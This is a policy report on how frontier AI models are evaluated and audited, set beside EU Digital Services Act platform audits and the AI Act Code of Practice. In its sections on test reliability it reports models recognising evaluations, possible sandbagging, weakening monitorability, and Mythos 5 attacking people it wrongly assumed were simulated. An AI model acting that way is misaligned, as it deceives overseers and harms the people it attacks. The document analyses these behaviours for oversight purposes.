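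Zero Energy's internal validity is good but imperfect. Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the test was somewhat easier than AISI intended. The error is unlikely to explain the whole result. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the control, and Sol failed every run. If Sol had the same head start, the head start alone can't have been enough to pass.

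External validity is weaker, because no security team was watching the network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%. The newer models' advantage against alert defenders may therefore be much smaller than the Zero Energy results suggest.

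Repeated runs help with reproducibility, but when there are only a few, chance can strongly affect the score. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Two equally able models would fairly often differ by that much. A result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so evaluators should publish the uncertainty with the score. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a test that the British and American institutes ran jointly, does this with 95% confidence intervals.

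The evaluator also needs scoring rules before starting. An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so AISI's phrase "every completed run" refers to 11 successes. It is reasonable to leave out a run that failed for reasons unrelated to the model, but an evaluator who could decide this after seeing the results could also leave out a real failure.

Deeper access can make an evaluator's findings more accurate but harder for outsiders to replicate, because the developer may keep the supporting evidence secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared a great deal of internal information, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

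### From a score to a threshold, and from there to risk

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities if it can find and develop attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

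Zero Energy looks like a test of the second route, but the comparison depends on what "hardened" means. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could break into a network with stronger security controls. Irregular found that the same model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be correct if Irregular's targets were better defended, but an outsider can't learn from either exactly where OpenAI draws the line. Auditors have the same reliability problem when their criteria are vague. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for the model. That was sensible, because a developer that waited for proof that a model had reached that level would benefit from weak tests.

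Thresholds for biological weapons can be even harder to apply because the scores come from expert judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a trial in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not reach the next threshold, but objects that the company never specified what number would have counted as reaching it. Without such a number, an evaluator can report an improvement but has nothing to compare it with.

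Crossing even a clear threshold shows only that a model has an ability. The risk also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards they would have to defeat, how well the targets defend themselves, and how much harm would follow. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer can do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. This advice seems right, because safeguards can fail and the next model with this ability may come from a developer with weaker ones.

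### Models that suspect a test

Models are getting better at recognising tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. This makes it harder to defend evaluators' usual assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere.

Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where Claude Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. It found strong signs of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these numbers and complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

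Evaluation awareness casts more doubt on tests of how a model chooses to behave than on tests of what it can do. If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour may not continue after release. Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

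The worry for capability evaluations is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. None of these figures shows a model doing this on a test of dangerous abilities, and a model that breaks into Zero Energy in twelve out of twelve attempts is plainly not hiding that ability. Sandbagging matters when a score is low, because the score alone is not enough to distinguish it from inability or poor elicitation.

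Evaluators can respond in several ways, but none is a complete solution. They can build more realistic tests, though the Mythos 5 incident shows the risks of doing so. They can also read the model's written reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues say can help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from a real limit. But this works only while the reasoning remains informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

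Fine-tuning and inspection of a model's internals may reveal abilities that the model does not show when prompted. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have helped uncover possible sandbagging in openly available models. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had evaluated a closed model with full white-box access.

Another response is to change how evaluators interpret bad results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This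 stops developers from dismissing a bad result on those grounds, but it doesn't make a good result more trustworthy.

### What an evaluator can sign

An evaluator can sign a statement that a model has at least a certain ability. In April, for example, AISI wrote that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. For Zero Energy, the statement might read: "This version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, broke into our simulated network in 12 of 12 runs without human help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model a head start." Those conditions have to be reported with the result, because a reader who sees only "12 of 12" will probably overestimate the model's ability to break into real companies' networks.

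A claim that a model lacks an ability has to be weaker than a claim that it has one. METR (2026) was "uncertain" whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it "unlikely". METR based this judgement on access through an interface and some information from Anthropic, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. It would be unreasonable to read a professional judgement made on these grounds as a guarantee.

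An evaluator can sometimes quantify what a model's failure shows. If a model fails all fifty independent attempts at a task, the evaluator can attest that a success rate above about 6% would have produced at least one success with 95% probability. This resembles an auditor's statement that "nothing has come to our attention", but it also shows readers how much testing was done. The result applies only to that task and method of elicitation, and only if the model was trying to succeed.

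An evaluator should be careful about attesting that a model complies with a safety framework. METR (2026) stated in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. An evaluator could attest to compliance if the developer had set a measurable threshold in advance and given them enough access to test it. They could not attest that the model was safe to release based on a capability test alone, because safety also depends on safeguards, users and defenders that they did not examine.

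## What have mandatory audits of online platforms found and missed?

The EU's Digital Services Act is the largest public trial of compliance auditing of technology companies. Outside auditors have examined the biggest online platforms and search engines every year since the Act took effect, and the first reports came out in late 2024. Some of the duties they check are simple, such as sending a receipt to a user who reports a post. Others require a platform to assess and reduce the harm it may do to elections, public health or children. These duties are much closer to what a frontier developer promises in its safety framework.

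### How a DSA audit works

Article 37 of the Act applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, a group that has included ChatGPT since August 2026, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). Each service hires and pays its own auditor, and the audit covers nearly all of the service's duties under the Act and any codes of conduct it has signed. The duties most relevant here are to identify and assess the "systemic risks" of the service (Article 34) and to reduce them (Article 35).

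The European Commission's delegated regulation sets the audit procedure. Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. It must also give the auditor access to its data, test environments, staff and premises. The auditor then sets criteria for each obligation, carries out the tests, and reaches a conclusion with reasonable assurance. Each conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor recommends changes wherever a conclusion is less than positive, and the platform must respond in an implementation report. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons.

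Facebook's audit revealed how the company interprets some terms in the Digital Services Act, which few outsiders would otherwise have known. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that Facebook takes "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours. The Act also tells platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook applies this to users with at least seven violations in a year and blocks them for 24 hours.

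An auditor who finds a platform's own benchmark too generous has few ways to say so. If the platform meets the benchmark and the auditor only has remarks about it, the Commission's rules call for an opinion of "positive with comments". A tally of opinions therefore doesn't distinguish a warning about a weak standard from a suggestion about filing. Holznagel thinks auditors should go further, because their job under the Act is to assess compliance with the law, not with the platform's reading of it. But EY, which audited Facebook, had agreed in its contract with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. It mostly used the Act's wording as its criteria, adding Meta's definitions where they existed.

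### Three rounds of results

The accounting firm KPMG has counted the results of the first two rounds.

| | Round one (late 2024) | Round two (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual conclusions that were negative | 11% | 6% |
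| Individual conclusions that were positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual conclusions that were positive | 72% | 79% |

The table counts 16 of the 19 services as failing in round one. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) shows that 18 services, all except Wikipedia, had at least one negative conclusion. Two of those 18 received no overall opinion, so they are not among the 16.

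KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of negative conclusions nearly halved in round two, but about five in six services still got a negative opinion overall, because a single breach is enough for one. Suppose a platform has 80 audited obligations and a 6% chance of breaching each one, independently of the others. Its chance of a clean record is 0.94^80, or about 0.7%, so cutting the breach rate from 11% to 6% would still leave it almost certain to fail. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a rate below about 0.9%. In practice, breaches cluster in particular companies, which helps explain how the adult site Stripchat and the messaging service Snapchat got through round two without any.

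The overall opinion is therefore a poor measure of progress. The individual conclusions are more useful, but they still need some care. KPMG's three percentages add up to 100 without the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so those obligations are left out of the count. Four services were also new in round two, and X had replaced a severe auditor with one that gave it no negative conclusions. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, but its auditor judged whole articles of the Act, and KPMG counted each conclusion once for every obligation in the article. KPMG also has an interest in the system looking healthy, because it conducts DSA audits itself, including those of TikTok and AliExpress in round one. Anyone can check its counts against the published reports, but its description of "steady improvement" is harder to check.

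The third round is still coming out. Some reports were missing on 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir published *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026), so a full count is not yet possible. This round also covers a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

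### What the negative conclusions were about

Most of the failures in the first round came from missing controls, incomplete records, or staff who did not follow the company's own procedures. Some platforms could not produce the data behind their transparency reports. Others processed users' reports of illegal content too slowly. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined all 19 reports and found significant discrepancies in how platforms met their transparency duties. These findings matter because outsiders had long suspected that platforms' published figures were unreliable but could not check them.

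In the second round of audits, platforms struggled most to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how they could challenge the decision. KPMG found negative conclusions on this obligation in 43% of audit reports, up from 15% a year earlier. Negative conclusions for being slow to handle reports from "trusted flaggers" rose from zero to 23%. These are expert organisations whose reports are supposed to get priority.

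The trend was the opposite for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. Negative conclusions on the rules about explaining these systems and offering an option without profiling fell from as high as 25% for some provisions in round one to zero in round two. KPMG attributes the earlier negative conclusions to insufficient controls. But even in round two, no service had controls good enough for its auditor to rely on them alone.

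### X changes its auditor

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. X's first auditor, the consultancy FTI Consulting, examined those duties anyway. It was the only auditor in round one to reach negative conclusions on them, according to Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but never produced it. FTI could not determine whether X had kept the documents supporting its risk assessment, because it could not verify that the necessary ones existed.

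FTI also criticised how X had assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how far they spread. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI expected it to consider also whether leaving the posts up created a risk. Almost nothing else in the first round came as close to judging the risk itself, but FTI still only faulted X for failing to do an analysis and did not measure how much harm the posts caused.

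X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation and no negative conclusion on any of the others, so FTI's findings on systemic risk had no follow-up.

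Albert thinks X replaced an inconvenient auditor with BDO, which it could expect to keep quiet. That is plausible, since BDO belongs to an industry group that had already published advice to withhold such conclusions. But the timing does not prove a motive. Companies may change auditors for ordinary reasons, some EU audit rules require it, and AliExpress also switched after a round in which its auditor had withheld judgement on the same duties. X could benefit even without a bad motive, because the Act let it reject the first auditor's recommendations and choose the next auditor, which had no obligation to follow up on the first one's work.

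### Why auditors withhold conclusions

BDO was following common practice. In round one, auditors reached no conclusion on several obligations for nine of the 19 services. Some of these gaps had nothing to do with investigations. Zalando's auditor could not test a duty about out-of-court dispute bodies because the Commission had not yet published its list of these bodies. But KPMG found gaps at every platform under formal investigation. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG reached none on six for TikTok. In both cases, these included the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

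The advice came from the European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. EY gave much the same explanation for Facebook, writing that the investigation might present "potentially significant contrary evidence". Albert suspects that the firms also fear being sued or disciplined if the Commission later contradicts them.

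Holznagel finds no basis for this in the Act. EY itself wrote that Meta had cooperated fully, so Meta had not obstructed the audit. The delegated regulation also requires more testing when outside information gives an auditor reasonable doubts, and he counts the opening of an investigation as such information. On his reading, auditors should give extra scrutiny to the duties they have been leaving out.

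The auditors' argument is reasonable for positive conclusions, since someone who knows that a regulator is collecting evidence against a company should hesitate to declare with high confidence that the company complied. The delegated regulation also allows an auditor to reach no conclusion. But the argument is much weaker for negative conclusions. If a risk assessment omits a subject the law requires it to cover, the Commission's evidence is unlikely to change that. FTI could reach a negative conclusion about X based on the documents X had, and failed to produce, without knowing what the Commission knew.

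### Comparing the audits with the Commission's findings

If audits detect breaches well, auditors should have criticised platforms for the failures the Commission later found. By the end of 2026, several cases allowed this comparison.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its advertising transparency and misleading verification badge. In 2026, it fined two online marketplaces. Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, reports that the Commission fined AliExpress for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products on its site, months after fining Temu €200 million for similar breaches.

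The European Commission has also issued preliminary findings, which platforms can still contest. In November it announced one against TikTok (European Commission, 2026), apparently over the way its feed draws users into a "rabbit hole" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). On 3 December it issued another against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta never properly assessed how likely or how severe this risk was.

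Meta also settled a separate case by promising to make illegal content easier to report and moderation decisions easier to challenge (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*; Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026). Such a settlement shows where the Commission thought there was a problem, but it does not establish a breach.

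| Service | Subject of the Commission's case | What the auditor had concluded |
|---|---|---|
| X | Advertising transparency, verification badge | Nothing: BDO withheld conclusions on duties under investigation in round two |
| AliExpress | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Nothing: KPMG withheld its conclusions in round one |
| Temu | Similar to AliExpress | No published audit report by December 2025 |
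| TikTok | Apparently the risks of its feed | Nothing on the main risk duties: KPMG withheld its conclusions in round one |
| Meta | Assessing and reducing the risk of scam advertisements | Nothing for Facebook: EY withheld its conclusions in round one |
| Meta | Reporting illegal content and handling complaints | Nothing on five of the relevant provisions for Facebook: EY withheld its conclusions in round one |

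In all of these comparisons, the auditors had given no answer. They had neither found the problem first nor cleared a platform that the Commission later found in breach.

This comparison is partly unfair to the audits. The Commission must open proceedings before it can find a breach, and most auditors stop giving conclusions on a duty once proceedings open. Almost any breach the Commission finds will therefore involve a duty the auditors skipped, however good they are at detecting breaches. A fair test would need audits completed before an investigation began, or more auditors willing to give conclusions during one, as FTI did. FTI's findings were still untested when the Commission fined X, because the Commission was still investigating X's compliance with its risk duties.

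The abstentions did leave readers less informed. The Commission says the risk from scam advertisements stayed much the same through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. An auditor reading the first assessment could have asked why it did not cover tactics that scammers were using repeatedly, such as fake endorsements from public figures. EY may well have noticed this omission, but it gave no conclusion on the duty, so readers of its report could not tell.

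A clearer example of a missed problem comes from outside the Commission's cases. The Act requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting in place after a user chose it. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention the problem. An auditor could have found it with a phone and a test account. EY's published tests were often narrow. For one duty, it inspected a submission through Facebook's reporting form and confirmed that a receipt arrived. Holznagel saw no sign that auditors had sent large numbers of reports to test the platforms' responses.

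### Judging the process or the risk

The audits have been good at finding missing documents and weak controls but have seldom judged the risk itself. In round two, auditors gave a positive conclusion in 87% of reports on whether platforms had kept the documents supporting their risk assessments, but in only 32% on whether platforms had properly assessed the risks, as Article 34 requires. On that second question, they were positive with comments in 45% of reports, negative in 5%, and reached no conclusion in 18%. The figures for reducing risks under Article 35 were similar, with 9% negative.

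The auditors' comments mostly concerned paperwork. Platforms have to assess a new feature before launching it if it is likely to have a critical effect on the risks. In round one, at least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when an assessment is needed. As Albert points out, they did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed, which would have meant deciding for themselves what counts as critical.

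In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the criteria YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, along with its reasons for the scores. EY's report does not make clear whether it considered the criteria sound. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other audits. A platform could therefore receive a positive conclusion on its risk assessment from an auditor that gave no assurance on the algorithms producing much of the risk.

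The delegated regulation does require auditors to consider whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing the risks before and after each safeguard. But most of its detailed instructions concern how the platform reached its decisions, and the Act sets no level of acceptable risk. Critics therefore disagree about how much of the problem is due to cautious auditors and how much to the law.

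Favourable audit conclusions have not reassured outside readers of the risk assessments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three years of the assessments and found five major gaps. The center writes in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form. It is an advocacy group and was judging usefulness more than legal compliance, so an auditor could accept its criticisms and still reach a positive conclusion, which is a weakness of the audits.

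Auditors can judge substance when they choose to. Pornhub has refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this reasoning and, in the round now coming out, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Whether a site checks ages is a fairly concrete question, which makes it easier to judge. Auditors can now also use the Commission's guidelines as a benchmark that the platform did not write.

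Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, propose that auditors assess less concrete risks by examining samples of the content itself. Samples taken before and after moderation would show what people are trying to post and what still reaches users, and lawyers could check both for illegal material. This would give an auditor evidence about whether moderation works, but it would provide little evidence of harm that builds up over months of scrolling.

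## What outside checks does EU law ask of general-purpose AI models?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not require companies that build AI models to undergo a yearly independent audit like the DSA's. Article 55 sets the main safety duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider (the company that puts the model on the EU market) must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not specify who should evaluate the model, and recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing.

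In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues requires outside evaluators in most cases where a new model could be more dangerous than earlier ones. Companies that have not signed the Code can show compliance with Article 55 in another way. For companies that have signed, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

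### When a provider needs an outside evaluator

Under Appendix 3.5, a provider must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to its own staff. This duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Providers must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The evaluators must be independent of the provider and have expertise in the hazard, experience in testing models and good information security. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has held a workshop on what these qualifications should mean in practice, which it describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

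A provider can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Appendix 2 sets three conditions for this:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may also disregard minor improvements that don't materially increase the risk.
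- The provider knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

This exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but it should rarely help a provider releasing its most capable model yet. For example, GPT-6 Astra was clearly better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI could not plausibly have used Sol as the reference model for that risk.

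But the reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. It qualifies if it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment and the AI Office has received the report, provided there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Small improvements could also add up. Suppose a company treats half a point on a cyber test as negligible, and each of ten successive models scores half a point more than the last. The tenth would be five points above the original reference model, though no single step would have triggered an outside evaluation. Appendix 2 does not expressly rule this out, but it requires a safety margin for measurement error, which would give the AI Office a reason to object.

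The other exemption is for a provider that looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. It must start searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint one, it may proceed without one, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also explain to the AI Office how it met these conditions.

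Suppose a company normally adds safeguards once a model scores 40% on a biology test, because it believes the danger starts at 50%. Without an outside evaluator, it might lower the trigger to 30%. The Code does not specify how large the adjustment should be, so a company could mention the uncertainty, leave the trigger at 40% and claim to have complied. The exemption also does not expressly depend on why evaluators declined. A provider that offered them too little time or access would have a weak case, because the Code requires it to provide enough of both, but the AI Office would have to find out what the provider had offered.

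### What the evaluator receives

Appendix 3.4 lists the resources that a model evaluation team needs, and Appendix 3.5 extends them to outside evaluators. These resources can include access, up to white-box level, to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. However, the provider only has to offer what is "appropriate" and may consider the security risks of deeper access.

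Evaluators should also get relevant information about the training data and earlier test results, along with enough computing power for long and repeated runs. They need engineering support to find software faults or refusals that would make the model look less capable than it is. Their elicitation of the model's capabilities has to match what likely misusers could achieve.

The time allowed must cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had half that with Claude Mythos 5.1. The AI Office could reasonably ask about this, but the shorter time does not prove that Anthropic broke its commitments, since the figure is only an example and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators to satisfy the Code.

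Measure 3.5 adds a check after release. The provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish the criteria it uses to choose them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who publish unwelcome findings while following the Code's rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker protection, because the Code leaves their existing confidentiality agreements in place. Such an agreement could keep a worrying finding from the public, at least until someone testing the released model found the same thing.

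### What the provider must write down

The central document is the Model Report, which the provider sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the claim that the systemic risks are acceptable and state what would undermine that justification. It must also include all relevant evaluation results, explain how the testers elicited and scored the model's abilities, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

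Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators and the reasons for choosing those evaluators. The AI Office does not have to approve the Model Report before the model is released. A provider acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one.

Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep detailed records of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least 10 years after release. Measure 10.2 requires the provider to publish summaries of its safety framework and Model Reports, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the provider may remove commercially sensitive details.

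### Whether an auditor could use these records

A compliance auditor could learn a lot from the records. She could compare the Model Report with the evaluation records and find the two untested weeks in the imagined release. But she would have difficulty with the wording of the company's promises.

| Promise under the Code | Evidence available | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator tested the model, or an exemption applied | Contracts, the public call, the explanation in the Model Report | Whether the evaluation or search took place |
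| The evaluator had adequate time and access | Login records, the evaluator's own account | How much time and access the evaluator had, but not whether it was adequate without a benchmark |
| Elicitation was at least state of the art | A description of the methods and the reasons for choosing them | That the company had reasons, which an expert would then have to judge |
| The Model Report arrived on time | Submission records | Whether the company met the deadline |
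| The remaining risk is acceptable | The company's risk tiers, safety margin and decision records | Whether the company followed its own criteria |

Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which is hardly more precise than the term itself. The rules on risk tiers are more precise. A provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. However, the provider chooses where each tier begins, so the tiers can be lenient.

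The AI Office has the same problem, according to Martino Lena (2026) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Lena argues that providers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating what a provider should choose. That would help an auditor identify the criteria, but the auditor would still need some basis for calling them unsuitable.

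Decision records may also be less reliable than technical records. The Code requires a provider to keep track of its key safety decisions, but the provider can wait to compile this information until the AI Office requests it, possibly years later. The 10-year rule appears after the list of technical documents, and the Code sets no separate period for decision records.

The Code requires something close to a compliance audit, but the provider can do it internally. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, a provider must assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, including any breaches and the reasons for them. Measure 8.1 also requires internal assurance for the board or another suitable independent body, with external assurance "as appropriate". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies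 this clause as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification and offers a checklist for applying it. A provider could probably comply without hiring an outside auditor.

### The dispute over mandatory outside checks

While the Code was still in draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for mandatory third-party assessments in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, published by the think tank Interface. They pointed to Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as cases where commercial incentives had undermined internal checks, and thought the problem would be worse for AI because evaluators have wide discretion over their methods. EU law already requires outside assessment of products such as syringes and boilers, and they saw the DSA as a particularly strong precedent. They added that small European companies building on a large model lack the bargaining power to demand evidence of its safety from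 the developer.

The DSA comparison looks weaker now that auditors have often withheld conclusions on the platforms' main risk duties. But Soder and Oueslati went beyond an audit by proposing both an independent review of the provider's risk management and tests of the model. The final Code requires outside testing in many cases but leaves outside review of risk management largely to the provider.

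Industry objections appear in two papers in the German parliament's lobby register, neither of which identifies the companies or associations behind it. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that mandatory outside assessment would go beyond the AI Act, since recital 114 allows either internal or external testing. It also said that there were few expert assessors and that the science of evaluation was too young for fixed qualifications. It proposed that the Code encourage outside assessment only when a model posed additional risks, the provider lacked sufficient in-house expertise, and a qualified assessor was available.

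The legal argument is fairly strong against a binding rule but weaker against a voluntary code, which companies can decline to sign. The shortage of assessors was a real problem, and the Code deals with it by exempting companies that search for an assessor and fail to find one. Requiring outside assessment only when a company lacks internal expertise would have been a mistake, because it would have exempted the companies with the largest safety teams, and those companies often build the most dangerous models. Outside assessors are useful partly because they have less to gain from a favourable result. The Code does apply a similar condition to security, where it requires outside reviews only if the provider's own expertise is inadequate.

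*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objected that the draft Code would give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access after release, whereas normal practice was to give access only to selected assessors, under strict security and confidentiality rules. It proposed that the Code also recognise bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, and other research that needs less access. These methods can find weak safeguards, but they are a poor substitute for testing a version of the model without safeguards, which shows what it could do if the safeguards failed.

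The final text resembles a compromise. Soder and Oueslati had proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption if a four-week search failed. The Code's example of 20 business days is the same length. The Code added the exemption for similar models and allowed providers to limit access for security reasons. It also partly addresses Küsters's complaint in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the role of external evaluations was unclear, although words such as "adequate" still leave much open to dispute.

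### How the rules work in practice

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI has since explained how its safety and security practices fit the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). A company that has not signed must still meet Article 55 but could argue that its own staff are enough to evaluate its models.

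Outside evaluators have tested several of the signatories' 2026 models. AISI and Irregular both tested the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, and AISI also tested those of GPT-6.2 Astra. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. These evaluations don't establish that OpenAI or Anthropic complied with Appendix 3.5, because a model may need an outside evaluation for each systemic risk. The Model Reports should show who tested what, but the public sees only summaries.

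The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual turnover. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), an implementing regulation took effect on 10 August that covers how the Commission obtains access to models and appoints independent experts. These powers could eventually matter more than the Code's own evaluation rules, since a provider cannot choose the regulator. But the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

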